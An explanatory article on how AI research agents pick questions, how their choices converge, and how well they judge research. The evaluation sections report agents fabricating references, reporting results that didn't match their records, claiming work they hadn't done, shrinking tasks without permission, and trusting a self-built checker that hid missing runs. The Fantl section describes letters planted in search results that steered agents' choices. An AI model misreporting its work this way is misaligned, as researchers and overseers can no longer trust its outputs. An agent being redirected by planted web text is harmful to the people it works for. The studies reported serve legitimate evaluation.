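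1. Write down the first three questions that come to mind. These stay in the running, but can't score more than 2 out of 5 for being non-obvious.
2. List at least six technologies that first became possible around 2024 or later. Describe what each one makes possible, then look for people outside computer science who couldn't make some judgement without it.
3. Write at least 12 questions from these combinations, with no single technology or field behind more than a third of them.
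4. Put every question through six checks.
5. Search for earlier work on the top five questions, try out the top three, and score every candidate.
6. Send the top five to a different model, GPT-6 Astra, for criticism.
7. Select the question with the highest total for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability.

Step 4 removes a question if the study doesn't need the new technology, if somebody has already applied that technology to the problem, or if the answer follows from the definitions. Public data must also exist for checking any judgements the AI makes, the agent must be able to use the technology, and each possible answer must change somebody's decision.

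Du and colleagues' question, whether a phone call after discharge reduces emergency visits, would fail immediately because it doesn't need a new technology. Researchers could have studied it decades ago. But it would easily pass the last check, because a hospital could hire nurses to make the calls if the answer were yes and spend the money elsewhere if it were no.

The person behind this system chose the research area and the criterion for selecting a question. The agent proposed the questions and selected one, but its instructions favour recent technology and public data.

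GPT-6 Astra made 119 criticisms over the five reported runs, and the agent adopted 89 of them at least partly. None changed which question the agent chose, which is unsurprising because the instructions forbade it from using the critic's rankings as a reason. But the criticism did improve the studies. In a study of Swiss crops, the agent had planned to calibrate and test its method against the same computer-classified map, which would have hidden any errors in the map. It switched to farmers' declarations of what they grew.

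### Thirteen versions of the instructions

Fujimura developed the system over 13 earlier runs, rewriting the instructions between runs. Fujimura also classified the candidate questions, and the table shows how they changed along with the part of the instructions that set the research area.

| Run | Research model | Area in the instructions | Candidate questions | Chosen study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
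| 001 | GPT-6 Sol | None | 2 of 2 about mathematics | A version of the birthday problem |
| 004 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science, with problems of the AI era welcome | 9 of 16 about AI or tools for it | Errors in coding agents' editing tools |
| 006 and 007 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science, for readers who are research agents | 31 of 37 about AI behaviour or research practice | In 006, whether agents check less when results support a hypothesis |
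| 008 | GPT-6.1 Sol | The same | 4 of 15 about AI behaviour or research practice | Reusing records of how models learn |
| 009 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Computer science, for researchers and practitioners | 11 of 15 about computer systems | Document retrieval |
| 011 | GPT-6.1 Sol | No field, but a hint about societal problems and open data | 14 of 15 about society | Industrial chemicals in drinking water |

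When given no research area or procedure, the agent chose a probability puzzle and finished in 12 minutes, although it had three hours. In run 010, which isn't in the table, nearly half the questions were about compression, storage, caching or duplicate data. Fujimura thinks the agent drew these topics from its own working conditions, because the instructions limited its storage and computing time.

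The largest change came with run 011, when Fujimura removed computer science as the field and added a sentence suggesting "themes such as discovering societal problems using open data". The same model had written no questions about society in the previous two runs. The new sentence named societal problems, so this doesn't show that an agent turns to them when it is free to choose. Fujimura didn't test removing the field without adding the sentence.

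None of these comparisons is a controlled experiment, because Fujimura changed other instructions at the same time, and sometimes the model too. For example, the new instructions in run 011 also told the agent not to take topics from its resource limits. Still, a jump from none to 14 out of 15 is hard to attribute to chance, and the most obvious cause is the sentence that named the new subject.

The 13 rewrites of the instructions also weaken the claim that nobody filtered the results. Fujimura reported every paper produced with the final instructions, but only after reading the earlier papers and revising whatever parts of the instructions had led to disappointing ones. An assistant based on Claude Opus 5.5 assessed each run, and its assessments informed the next version of the instructions.

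### Five papers and 77 candidates

Fujimura then froze the system and reported five runs. The agent took between 33 and 72 minutes to choose each topic and wrote 77 candidate questions in all, every one about society or the environment. It chose these five:

- whether satellite data can detect a year's change in tree cover
- how much published weather forecasts reveal about the chance that several places will pass a temperature limit together
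- how to resample farmland to track the diversity of Swiss crops
- how to distribute training examples so that a map picks up small wetlands
- whether satellite data help to match wetlands that flood in similar ways.

Four of the five studies used satellite embeddings, which summarise a year of observations of each patch of land as a list of numbers. AlphaEarth, one set of these embeddings, and GenCast, a weather model, were on the agent's list of technologies in all five runs. The last two studies both relied on the US National Wetlands Inventory, and the first question the agent wrote down in each run was about heat. The runs were separate sessions, and the instructions forbade the agent from reading earlier ones, though no technical barrier prevented it.

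Every run produced a finished paper without research advice from a person. A reviewer based on Claude Opus 5.5 reran the analysis for each draft and reproduced the numbers. Most of the problems it found were in the interpretation. In the last wetland study, shuffled satellite data changed the results as much as the real data did, but the abstract still described the satellite data as useful. After the review, the agent rewrote the paper to say that it hadn't established any benefit from the satellite data.

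Two further models then read only the final papers, each reviewing every paper twice. These are their average scores:

| | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse Wonder |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, out of 10 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Correctness, out of 5 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Novelty, out of 5 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Generality, out of 5 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| The research question, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Gemini rated all five papers good enough for a workshop. Muse rated them good enough in three of its ten reviews and borderline in the other seven. Neither model clearly recommended any paper for the main track of a leading conference. Nobody has calibrated these scores against human decisions, so the pattern among them is more useful than their absolute level. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the models rated the main answer as partly predictable from the study's design, which is a weakness in the research question rather than in its execution.

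Fujimura also departed from the pre-registration, the plan filed before the results were in. The plan was to run a pilot, exclude it, and count the next five runs. After seeing the results of three of those, Fujimura decided to count the pilot and cancel the fifth run. The files were identical, and both reviewers gave the pilot the lowest or joint-lowest overall score, so including it didn't inflate the averages. But it made the headline result, "All five runs finished", more likely, because it replaced a run that might have failed with one that Fujimura already knew had finished.

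### A thousand agents on one platform

Fujimura's agent worked alone. In a much larger experiment, agents from many laboratories shared a platform where they could read and criticise one another's work. alphaXiv, a website for discussing preprints (papers that haven't been peer-reviewed), hosted the experiment from 19 August to 12 November 2026.

The organisers released their own report on 19 November, without peer review, and the figures here come from press coverage of it. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports 936 studies and nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories. *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, on the Vietnamese news site Soha, gives 936 as the number of both agents and manuscripts, which may be a mix-up.

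Each laboratory chose a model, a topic and a budget. The agents then read the literature, proposed hypotheses, ran experiments on computers and wrote up the results, including failures. They exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms. One laboratory started a journal with agents as authors, editors and reviewers, and the reviewers reran the code.

Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar recent preprints by people, without knowing which were which. iXBT gives these average scores out of 10:

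| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims supported by the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

If AI judges prefer the way AI writes, that would presumably raise the agents' scores in every row, so it can't explain why people scored higher on novelty and significance. The lead on rigour needs more caution. According to Soha, testing important review comments by rerunning the code and checking the data reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. Those cases had already drawn serious criticism, so the result doesn't mean that half of all 936 studies are wrong. It does suggest that reading a manuscript is a poor way to judge its rigour.

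The organisers found that the agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests. This happened even though 35 laboratories had picked the topics and models, which should have produced more variety than Fujimura's single set-up. People also had to review the papers at the end and decide which results deserved attention. It is less clear how much they intervened before then, because the laboratories reported that themselves.

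### Drifting towards the easier parts of a question

An agent given a fixed research question still has to decide which parts of it to pursue. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* tested these smaller choices in Station, a simulated research community of six agents built on three language models. The researchers took questions from three papers that ICLR had selected for talks, hid the findings and turned off web access. They split each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts beforehand, then counted how many the agents rediscovered.

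| Question | Station | Codex with several agents | The AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a program trained to solve a box-pushing puzzle plan ahead? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How does a network store and forget information over time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

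The puzzle paper appeared in 2025, so it may have been in the models' training data. However, The AI Scientist-v2 ran on the same three models and recovered far less, so memory alone can't explain Station's lead.

The agents did worst on the third question, which left them the most freedom. The other two came with a trained model to examine, but for this one the agents had to train their own networks. They often tried to make the networks remember better, which produces a score, and neglected how networks forget. The researchers call this the streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there.

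Station has two defences against it. A supervisor agent holds the other agents to their proposals for a fixed period, and every 50 rounds the system makes the agents reconsider whether a human researcher would find their work new and important. When the researchers removed both defences, recovery on the puzzle question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. Station was still well ahead of the other systems, so most of its advantage came from something else, possibly the mix of agents pursuing their own directions.

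The recovery score rewards agents for finding what the human authors found, so an agent that made a different but equally valuable discovery would get no credit. The researchers partly addressed this with two questions that were not based on a paper, and the agents produced some findings that closely matched papers released after the agents' training data ended. People supplied these questions too, and searched the output by hand for anything interesting.

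### Many agents, few projects

Convergence on the same projects is a minor problem for one laboratory running one agent, but a serious one when thousands of agents choose at the same time. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) reports that Fantl's team at Averroes Labs let 120 agents each choose an AI safety project. Their choices were as concentrated as if they had been split evenly across roughly 60 projects. With a weighted random draw, the equivalent number of projects rose to about 890.

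It sounds impossible for 120 agents to spread over 890 projects. The figure makes sense if it describes how rarely two agents choose the same one. A common way to calculate it is

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that an agent chooses project $i$. The sum is the chance that two agents match, and $N$ is the number of equally popular projects that would give the same chance. Among 120 agents there are 7,140 possible pairs. On this definition, about 119 pairs would share a project when $N$ is 60, and about eight when it is 890.

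To choose a project at random, an agent splits its field into 5 to 10 options and weights each by how much promising work it contains. It picks one with a random-number generator, then repeats the process within that option until it reaches a single testable project.

Suppose the hospital's agents weight telephone calls at 0.40, home visits at 0.35 and text messages at 0.25. If every agent takes the option with the highest weight, they all study telephone calls. If each agent instead picks at random according to the weights, the chance that two agents match is 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25², or 0.345. The chance that they match in all three of three such rounds is 0.345³, or about 0.04, the same as if each had picked at random from about 24 equally likely projects. With more options in each round, the agents would spread across more projects.

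The random-number generator is essential. When agents listed options and then took their favourite, their choices weren't clearly more spread out than those of agents with no help, and language models are unreliable at picking at random without a tool. In an exploratory test in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), reasoning made this problem worse for groups of agents that shared the same background note, but the effect vanished when each agent had its own private identifier.

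The draw will sometimes send an agent to a project it considers second-rate, and Fantl admits that the team couldn't measure this drawback. To measure whether agents would take advice to use the method, the team placed about 50 versions of a letter recommending it in the search results of about 5,300 agents that were looking for a research direction. Changing only the title raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that made the draw from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. Letters that gave advice worked better than letters that gave orders. These results suggest that someone who publishes a web page with a suitable title can influence what somebody else's agent decides to study.

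Agents can also converge on the same topics because they see what others have chosen. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026), communities of agents that saw earlier reading choices selected fewer papers and covered less of the available research. Social influence could have contributed to the familiar topics on alphaXiv, but it probably doesn't explain Fujimura's runs, which had no contact with one another.

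Some overlap between agents' research questions is useful. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes Research City, where groups of agents filed about 150 research proposals and a panel of AI judges awarded grants. Several groups that had never exchanged a message tested the same claim, and they didn't all reach the same answer. If every group had chosen a different question, only one would have tested the claim, and nobody would have known that its answer was in doubt.

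### Is it the models or the instructions?

Fujimura's agent may have kept returning to AlphaEarth because of the model's tendencies, or because the instructions left few other options. The agent was told to choose a recent technology with public outputs and public data to check it against. Fujimura suspects both causes, but used only one research model in the five runs and never changed the instructions.

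The instructions ruled out some alternatives. In the last run, the agent dropped the question with the second-highest score, whether software that separates sounds preserves faint bird calls, because the software wasn't available. Available data also influences what people study, even without such a rule. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes a study which found that scientists who use AI move towards subjects with plenty of data, and that the range of topics shrinks by 4.63%.

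However, the order of events suggests that the model was the cause. The agent wrote its first question, about heat, before applying any of the checks, and it listed AlphaEarth and GenCast before it had to find public data for a study. In the development runs, seven questions from run 009 reappeared in run 010, before Fujimura had introduced the six checks. In Fantl's account, agents asked only to choose an AI safety project also chose similar ones.

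Models also seem to favour different subjects. When the instructions named research agents as the readers, 31 of Claude Opus 5.5's 37 questions were about AI behaviour or research practice, compared with 4 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 15. Later, with instructions in Japanese about societal problems, Claude used Japanese institutions and data in 14 of 15 questions, while GPT-6.1 Sol used none.

Most likely, the model keeps producing the same short list, and the instructions then cut it to the same few candidates. GenCast was on the list five times, but AlphaEarth was the one that ended up in four of the papers, probably because its data were easy to get and check.

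An experiment could separate the two causes by having two models each write questions under two sets of instructions, one that requires open data and checkable answers and one that doesn't. The second set would need a new hint, because Fujimura's sentence about societal problems mentions open data. Researchers could run each of the four combinations 20 times and count how often two runs name the same technology or dataset.

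| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Both models repeat themselves much less without the demands | The instructions |
| Each model still repeats itself, but the two models have different favourites | Habits of each model |
| Both models still choose the same few resources | Something the models share, such as training data, or an area with few good options |

If the last result occurred, giving human researchers the same instructions would help explain it. If they also chose AlphaEarth, the area would be the more likely cause.

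The agents wouldn't need to carry out any of the studies. Fujimura has already run six short trials that stopped once the agent had written its questions. Even if each run took 57 minutes, the average time the agent took to choose a topic in the reported runs, all 80 runs would take about 75 hours.

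## How good the agents' research judgement is

Fujimura's agent finished a paper in every run, but reviewers gave the papers low marks for novelty and generality. Fujimura concludes that research agents now need the most work on formulating questions that matter. Research judgement consists of picking a promising question, choosing the next step once a study is under way, and dropping an idea that has reached a dead end.

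Suppose the hospital's agent is investigating why telephone calls reduce emergency visits. It picks an explanation to test, such as fewer mistakes with medicines. If a pilot finds no effect, the agent has to decide whether to enlarge the trial, measure something else or try another explanation. It may eventually have to reject the explanation.

An agent can persist with a bad idea, or drop a good one after a test too small to show whether it works. Du and colleagues found that calls lowered emergency visits by about 12% over a month. If 20% of patients would normally make such a visit, a trial with 100 patients in each group would be underpowered, missing an effect of that size more than nine times in ten.

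### Ideas that scored well until somebody tried them

The best-known test of the first part is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). In it, 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, each wrote one idea. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same seven topics, such as reducing bias or factual errors in language models. A language model rewrote all the ideas in one style, and 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where each idea came from.

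The reviewers rated the agent's ideas more novel, at 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84 for the human ideas. This is a moderate difference, a little under half a standard deviation. Overall scores were almost the same, at 4.85 for the agent and 4.68 for the humans. The human ideas were generally not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their idea only in the top 43% of those they had worked on.

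The agent was better at producing ideas than at choosing among them. It wrote 4,000 for each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked those by comparing them in pairs. When one of the researchers picked 49 ideas from the same pool by hand, only 17 matched the agent's choices, and the hand-picked ideas had a higher average overall score, 5.34. Human reviewers also found it hard to judge ideas. Si and colleagues found that two groups of reviewers agreed on which ideas were among the best and which among the worst only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

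A follow-up tested whether the ideas worked. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either a human idea (19 projects) or an AI idea (24 projects). They spent an average of 103 hours on each, and could adjust details such as the dataset but not the central method. Another 58 researchers reviewed the results, again without knowing whose ideas they were. These are the average scores out of 10:

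| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, and every difference was statistically significant. It is safe to conclude that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but less clear that the human ideas ended up better. If each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, the human ideas had a statistically significant overall lead of 0.59 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations. But reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence, and with one average score per project, none of the human leads was significant.

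Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and the scores of a newer model's ideas might drop less. The more lasting finding is that scores given before the work mostly correlated only weakly with scores given after it. For the AI ideas, excitement scores before and after the work had a moderately negative correlation. Most of the research agents described earlier choose their questions using this kind of early score.

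### Papers that look better than the work behind them

More recent agents can carry out their own ideas, so researchers can judge the idea and the work together. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents the name of a field, such as operating system design, and short guidelines. The agents chose a question, ran the experiments and wrote the paper. Each agent made three attempts in each of 13 fields, producing 117 papers in total at about nine dollars each.

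An automated reviewer scored each paper from the text alone. All three agents then reviewed every paper with access to the code and experimental records, and the researchers checked the numbers and references themselves.

| Agent | Score from the text, out of 10 | Score with code and records | Papers with results that didn't match the records | Papers with fabricated references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
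| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code with K2.5 | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

An automated reviewer that read only the text scored Claude Code's papers between those that ICLR rejected in 2025 (5.34) and those it accepted (5.59). Those two scores are only 0.25 points apart, whereas human reviewers had separated the same accepted and rejected papers by 1.52 points, so Claude Code's score is weak evidence of quality. Once reviewers could see the code, every agent's score fell, and Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

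The agents chose different kinds of studies, even though they all received the same fields. Codex wrote empirical studies 87% of the time, often small pilots that couldn't settle their question. Kimi Code proposed a new method in 79% of its papers, usually with a catchy name, but often failed to build everything it had planned. All three agents wrote their experiments in Python, even for operating systems, where researchers would more naturally use a language such as C. They spent almost no time improving their work after the first version, and the researchers found that lack of computing power wasn't the main obstacle.

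### Choosing the next step

A finished paper is the result of hundreds of small decisions, and a good way to study them is to stop a real project halfway and ask what should happen next. Anthropic did this with its own researchers' work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes the comparison:

1. Anthropic took sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing.
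2. It found 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track.
3. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked for the next step.
4. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

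Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than the company's researchers. On 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, according to a footnote.

The two figures together give a rough idea of how a model would do over a whole session. If a fraction $d$ of the decisions are detours, and the 20% applies to Mythos Preview, its suggestion would win with probability

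$$0.64\,d + 0.20\,(1-d)$$

This is above one half only when $d$ is greater than about 0.68, so a researcher would have to be taking a detour at more than two thirds of these moments before the model's suggestions won most of the time. A researcher who takes detours less often would do better to use the model as a second opinion when stuck.

The comparison is more useful for tracking progress, since the models were tested on the same moments. A rise of 13 points in five months is encouraging, although with 129 moments each percentage could be off by about eight points either way. The judge is another weakness, because it had the outcome of the researcher's path but could only estimate the outcome of the model's, which nobody had followed. It was also a Claude model judging other Claude models, but the low score on the strong moments shows that it didn't favour them automatically.

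### Six days on two unpublished questions

An agent that does single steps well may still not know when a whole project needs a new direction. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the main question from a paper that wasn't yet public, so it couldn't have memorised the answer or found it online, and asked the paper's authors to review the result.

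They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS. The first was about how the personas a language model can adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The second was about how to detect when new data differ from the data given to a pretrained tabular model such as TabPFN. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate GPU credits.

The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1.

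The projects started well. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature review and said the agents' first hypotheses were similar to their own early approaches. The agents also ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines without help. That surprised the team's collaborators, since nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents first ran into trouble when interpreting their early results. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours to explore three methods, but after five hours a quick test of the first looked promising, and the agent ignored the other two. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly using artificial changes to the data. It had 110 hours left to design a stronger test or look for a seventh approach, but it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen,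 who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The six attempts may have failed because they were flawed, rather than because the problem has no solution.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but buried them among minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. According to David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

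Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex to check whether the model or the software around it had caused the earlier problems. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending all 3,000 dollars in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, which left little money to test its best one properly. It improved on the earlier run by finding a real dataset in which the population had changed, but its study was still underpowered and contributed nothing new.

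Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and both were about machine learning. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had spent months on their own answers, so they may have preferred their own approach. That preference probably doesn't explain the verdicts, because the AI reviewers had no such stake and made similar criticisms. But the set-up may have encouraged negative results, since the agents had to hand in a paper and couldn't just report that they had failed.

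Some of the team's leading members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process, and they say this could have influenced the study's design and interpretation. The co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had settled on a conclusion early and stuck to it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two team members, describes the findings as tentative and proposes including people with opposing views in the core team next time.

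### Fifteen directions set by scientists

A larger study found similar habits outside machine learning. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, for follow-ups to their own papers that they would consider worth publishing. The scientists proposed 15 directions in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. About half had no single number to improve. For example, one was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate before it fails.

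Nine agents each attempted all 15, working from the original paper, its code and data, and a full list of the conditions their work had to meet. They had no time limit, and the researchers restarted an agent up to five times if its work was incomplete. GPT-6 Astra then graded each paper, along with its code and records, on honesty, completeness and whether it met the scientist's standard.

| Agent | Passed every honesty check | Complete | Met the scientist's full standard | Met at least 90% of that standard |
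|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The other five agents together | 0 of 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The grading is harsh because a paper fails if it misses a single condition. Most of the incomplete papers lacked a required file or record, such as a dated plan written before the experiments, which doesn't necessarily make the science wrong. But 83 of the 135 papers also missed the scientific targets, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra ranked first, but it graded its own papers, which may have given it an advantage. Even so, none of its papers met every condition.

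The researchers read the full records of 64 attempts to find out what had gone wrong. In 58, the agent had accepted a weak check as proof that its work was finished. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that ran them. It then built a checker from that program's list instead of the original plan. The checker reported that all 41 runs were complete, and the agent accepted this result every time it reviewed its work.

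In 34 attempts, the agent noticed that it hadn't met a requirement and wrote this up as a limitation instead of trying to fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, developed a method that missed its target and did worse than the existing one on all three new materials it tried. After many attempts to improve the method, it acknowledged these failures and started writing the paper. Reporting a failure honestly is good scientific practice, but the scientist had asked for a method that worked, and the agent had no time limit for finding one.

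In 21 attempts, agents also reduced the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison. When Lee and colleagues compared different tasks attempted by the same agent, longer runs weren't associated with better results. This makes it less likely that the six-day limit caused the failures in the shadow evaluations.

### Measurable problems and familiar ideas

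In all these tests, people chose at least the field, and often the exact question. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that agents aren't built to make discoveries in the natural sciences on their own, partly because they still rely on people to choose the problem. Their case about questions and ideas has four steps:

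1. **Machine learning needs numbers.** A system has to optimise a score and usually needs a lot of data, so people and agents that use it are drawn to problems with both. The paper calls this the McNamara fallacy, after the US defence secretary: people measure what is easy to measure, then treat the rest as unimportant.
2. **Published papers leave out failures.** A model trained on them learns what worked, but much less about what other scientists tried and gave up on.
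3. **Training rewards familiar answers.** Developers adjust language models towards responses that human raters prefer, and the raters tend to share the consensus of their field.
4. **More of the same won't help.** A larger model trained on the same papers and preferences would repeat the consensus more fluently, and extra agents would choose among the same ideas.

Hospital records include readmissions, so an agent can study them immediately. But the records don't cover how frightened patients feel in their first week at home, and an agent that looks for a well-defined target and plenty of data would probably never propose studying that.

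In one experiment, researchers gave 12 models from four companies 102 papers in materials science and biology, and asked each model for ten new hypotheses extending each paper. They then scored how similar the hypotheses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In materials science, hypotheses from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. Ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, while ten hypotheses made up of one from each of ten models amounted to only 3.6.

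So asking several models adds little variety. But the experiment doesn't establish that preference training is the cause, and the researchers say only that the results are "consistent with" it. Every model also read the same paper before answering. Ten scientists who had just read that paper might suggest similar follow-ups too, and without a human comparison it is hard to know how narrow a range 3.6 ideas is.

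In April 2026, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The measure of success was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, although the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic notes that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring system. The agents in the shadow evaluations, which had no such score and had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, did badly.

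The strongest reply to Bisht and colleagues is that the agents began with reasonable ideas but tested them badly and recovered poorly when the tests failed. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations thought the first hypotheses were reasonable and interesting, and the researchers who rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ideas in 2024 found them more novel than their colleagues' ideas. If training had pushed the models towards dull consensus, the effect should have appeared in these opening ideas.

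Developers may be able to train that skill. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations spotted many of the real flaws, so developers could train agents to score well with them. Research quality would then be measurable, contrary to the assumption in the first step of the argument. Anthropic's rise from 51% to 64% also suggests that judgement is improving as models do.

This reply is convincing about how agents develop a question, but it doesn't show that AI reviewers can tell good work from bad, which they must do to be useful for training. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations saw only bad papers, so they may reject everything. The automated reviewer that Zhang and colleagues tested was too lenient, and recommended accepting 52% of the human papers that ICLR had rejected.

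The agents' difficulty with dead ends also supports the second step of the argument. If papers rarely describe abandoned projects, a model has few examples of when to change course. Failed attempts can be valuable training data. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failed experiments was better than experienced chemists at predicting the right conditions for making new crystals.

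The other gap is that the reply barely covers how agents choose a question. The shadow evaluations gave agents the question, and the 2024 study fixed the topics. The agents that chose their own questions on alphaXiv and in Fujimura's runs often returned to familiar topics or the same few datasets, but Fujimura's instructions had asked for public data. Zhang and colleagues' 117 papers come closest to a fair test, since the agents could ask anything within a field, but the people who inspected those papers checked only their honesty. They left novelty to the automated reviewers because they considered it too subjective to judge by hand.

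## Who sets research direction inside AI laboratories

Most of the evidence on research judgement so far comes from tests. AI companies give their agents real work, including on the next generation of models, so their records could show which decisions people keep when agents can do much of the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic have started to publish figures, but they choose what to measure. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that public evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

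### What OpenAI's agents spend their time on

In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Someone has to define these tasks first, so the system can be very capable without choosing what to study.

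To find out what researchers delegate, OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. The scheme has six phases, shown here with examples from a trial like Fraser Health's:

| Phase | What it covers | In a trial of telephone calls |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Studying calls instead of home visits |
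| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Assigning patients to calls at random |
| Build | Code and datasets | Linking the discharge and emergency records |
| Run | Training, evaluation and hardware | Making the calls |
| Analyse | Experiments and models | Comparing emergency visits |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback and decisions | Writing the paper |

OpenAI measured output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs grew notably after that. High-level planning remained "a minimal fraction".

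A small share of planning in an agent's output is weaker evidence of human control than it looks, because decisions take few tokens. If an agent writes 2,000 tokens to choose a project and 2 million to carry it out, planning makes up only about 0.1% of its output, even though the agent made the choice alone. The count also excludes what people do away from the agent. If a researcher asks for ten ideas and picks one elsewhere, only the list is in the data.

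Running time has a similar problem, because an agent that spends eight hours on an experiment nobody needed still adds a full workday to the total. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this is 24.8 hours of combined running time, spread over agents working in parallel. By October, the organisation was using 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

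### Success on the tasks researchers hand over

The November report also estimates how often agents complete a researcher's task on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

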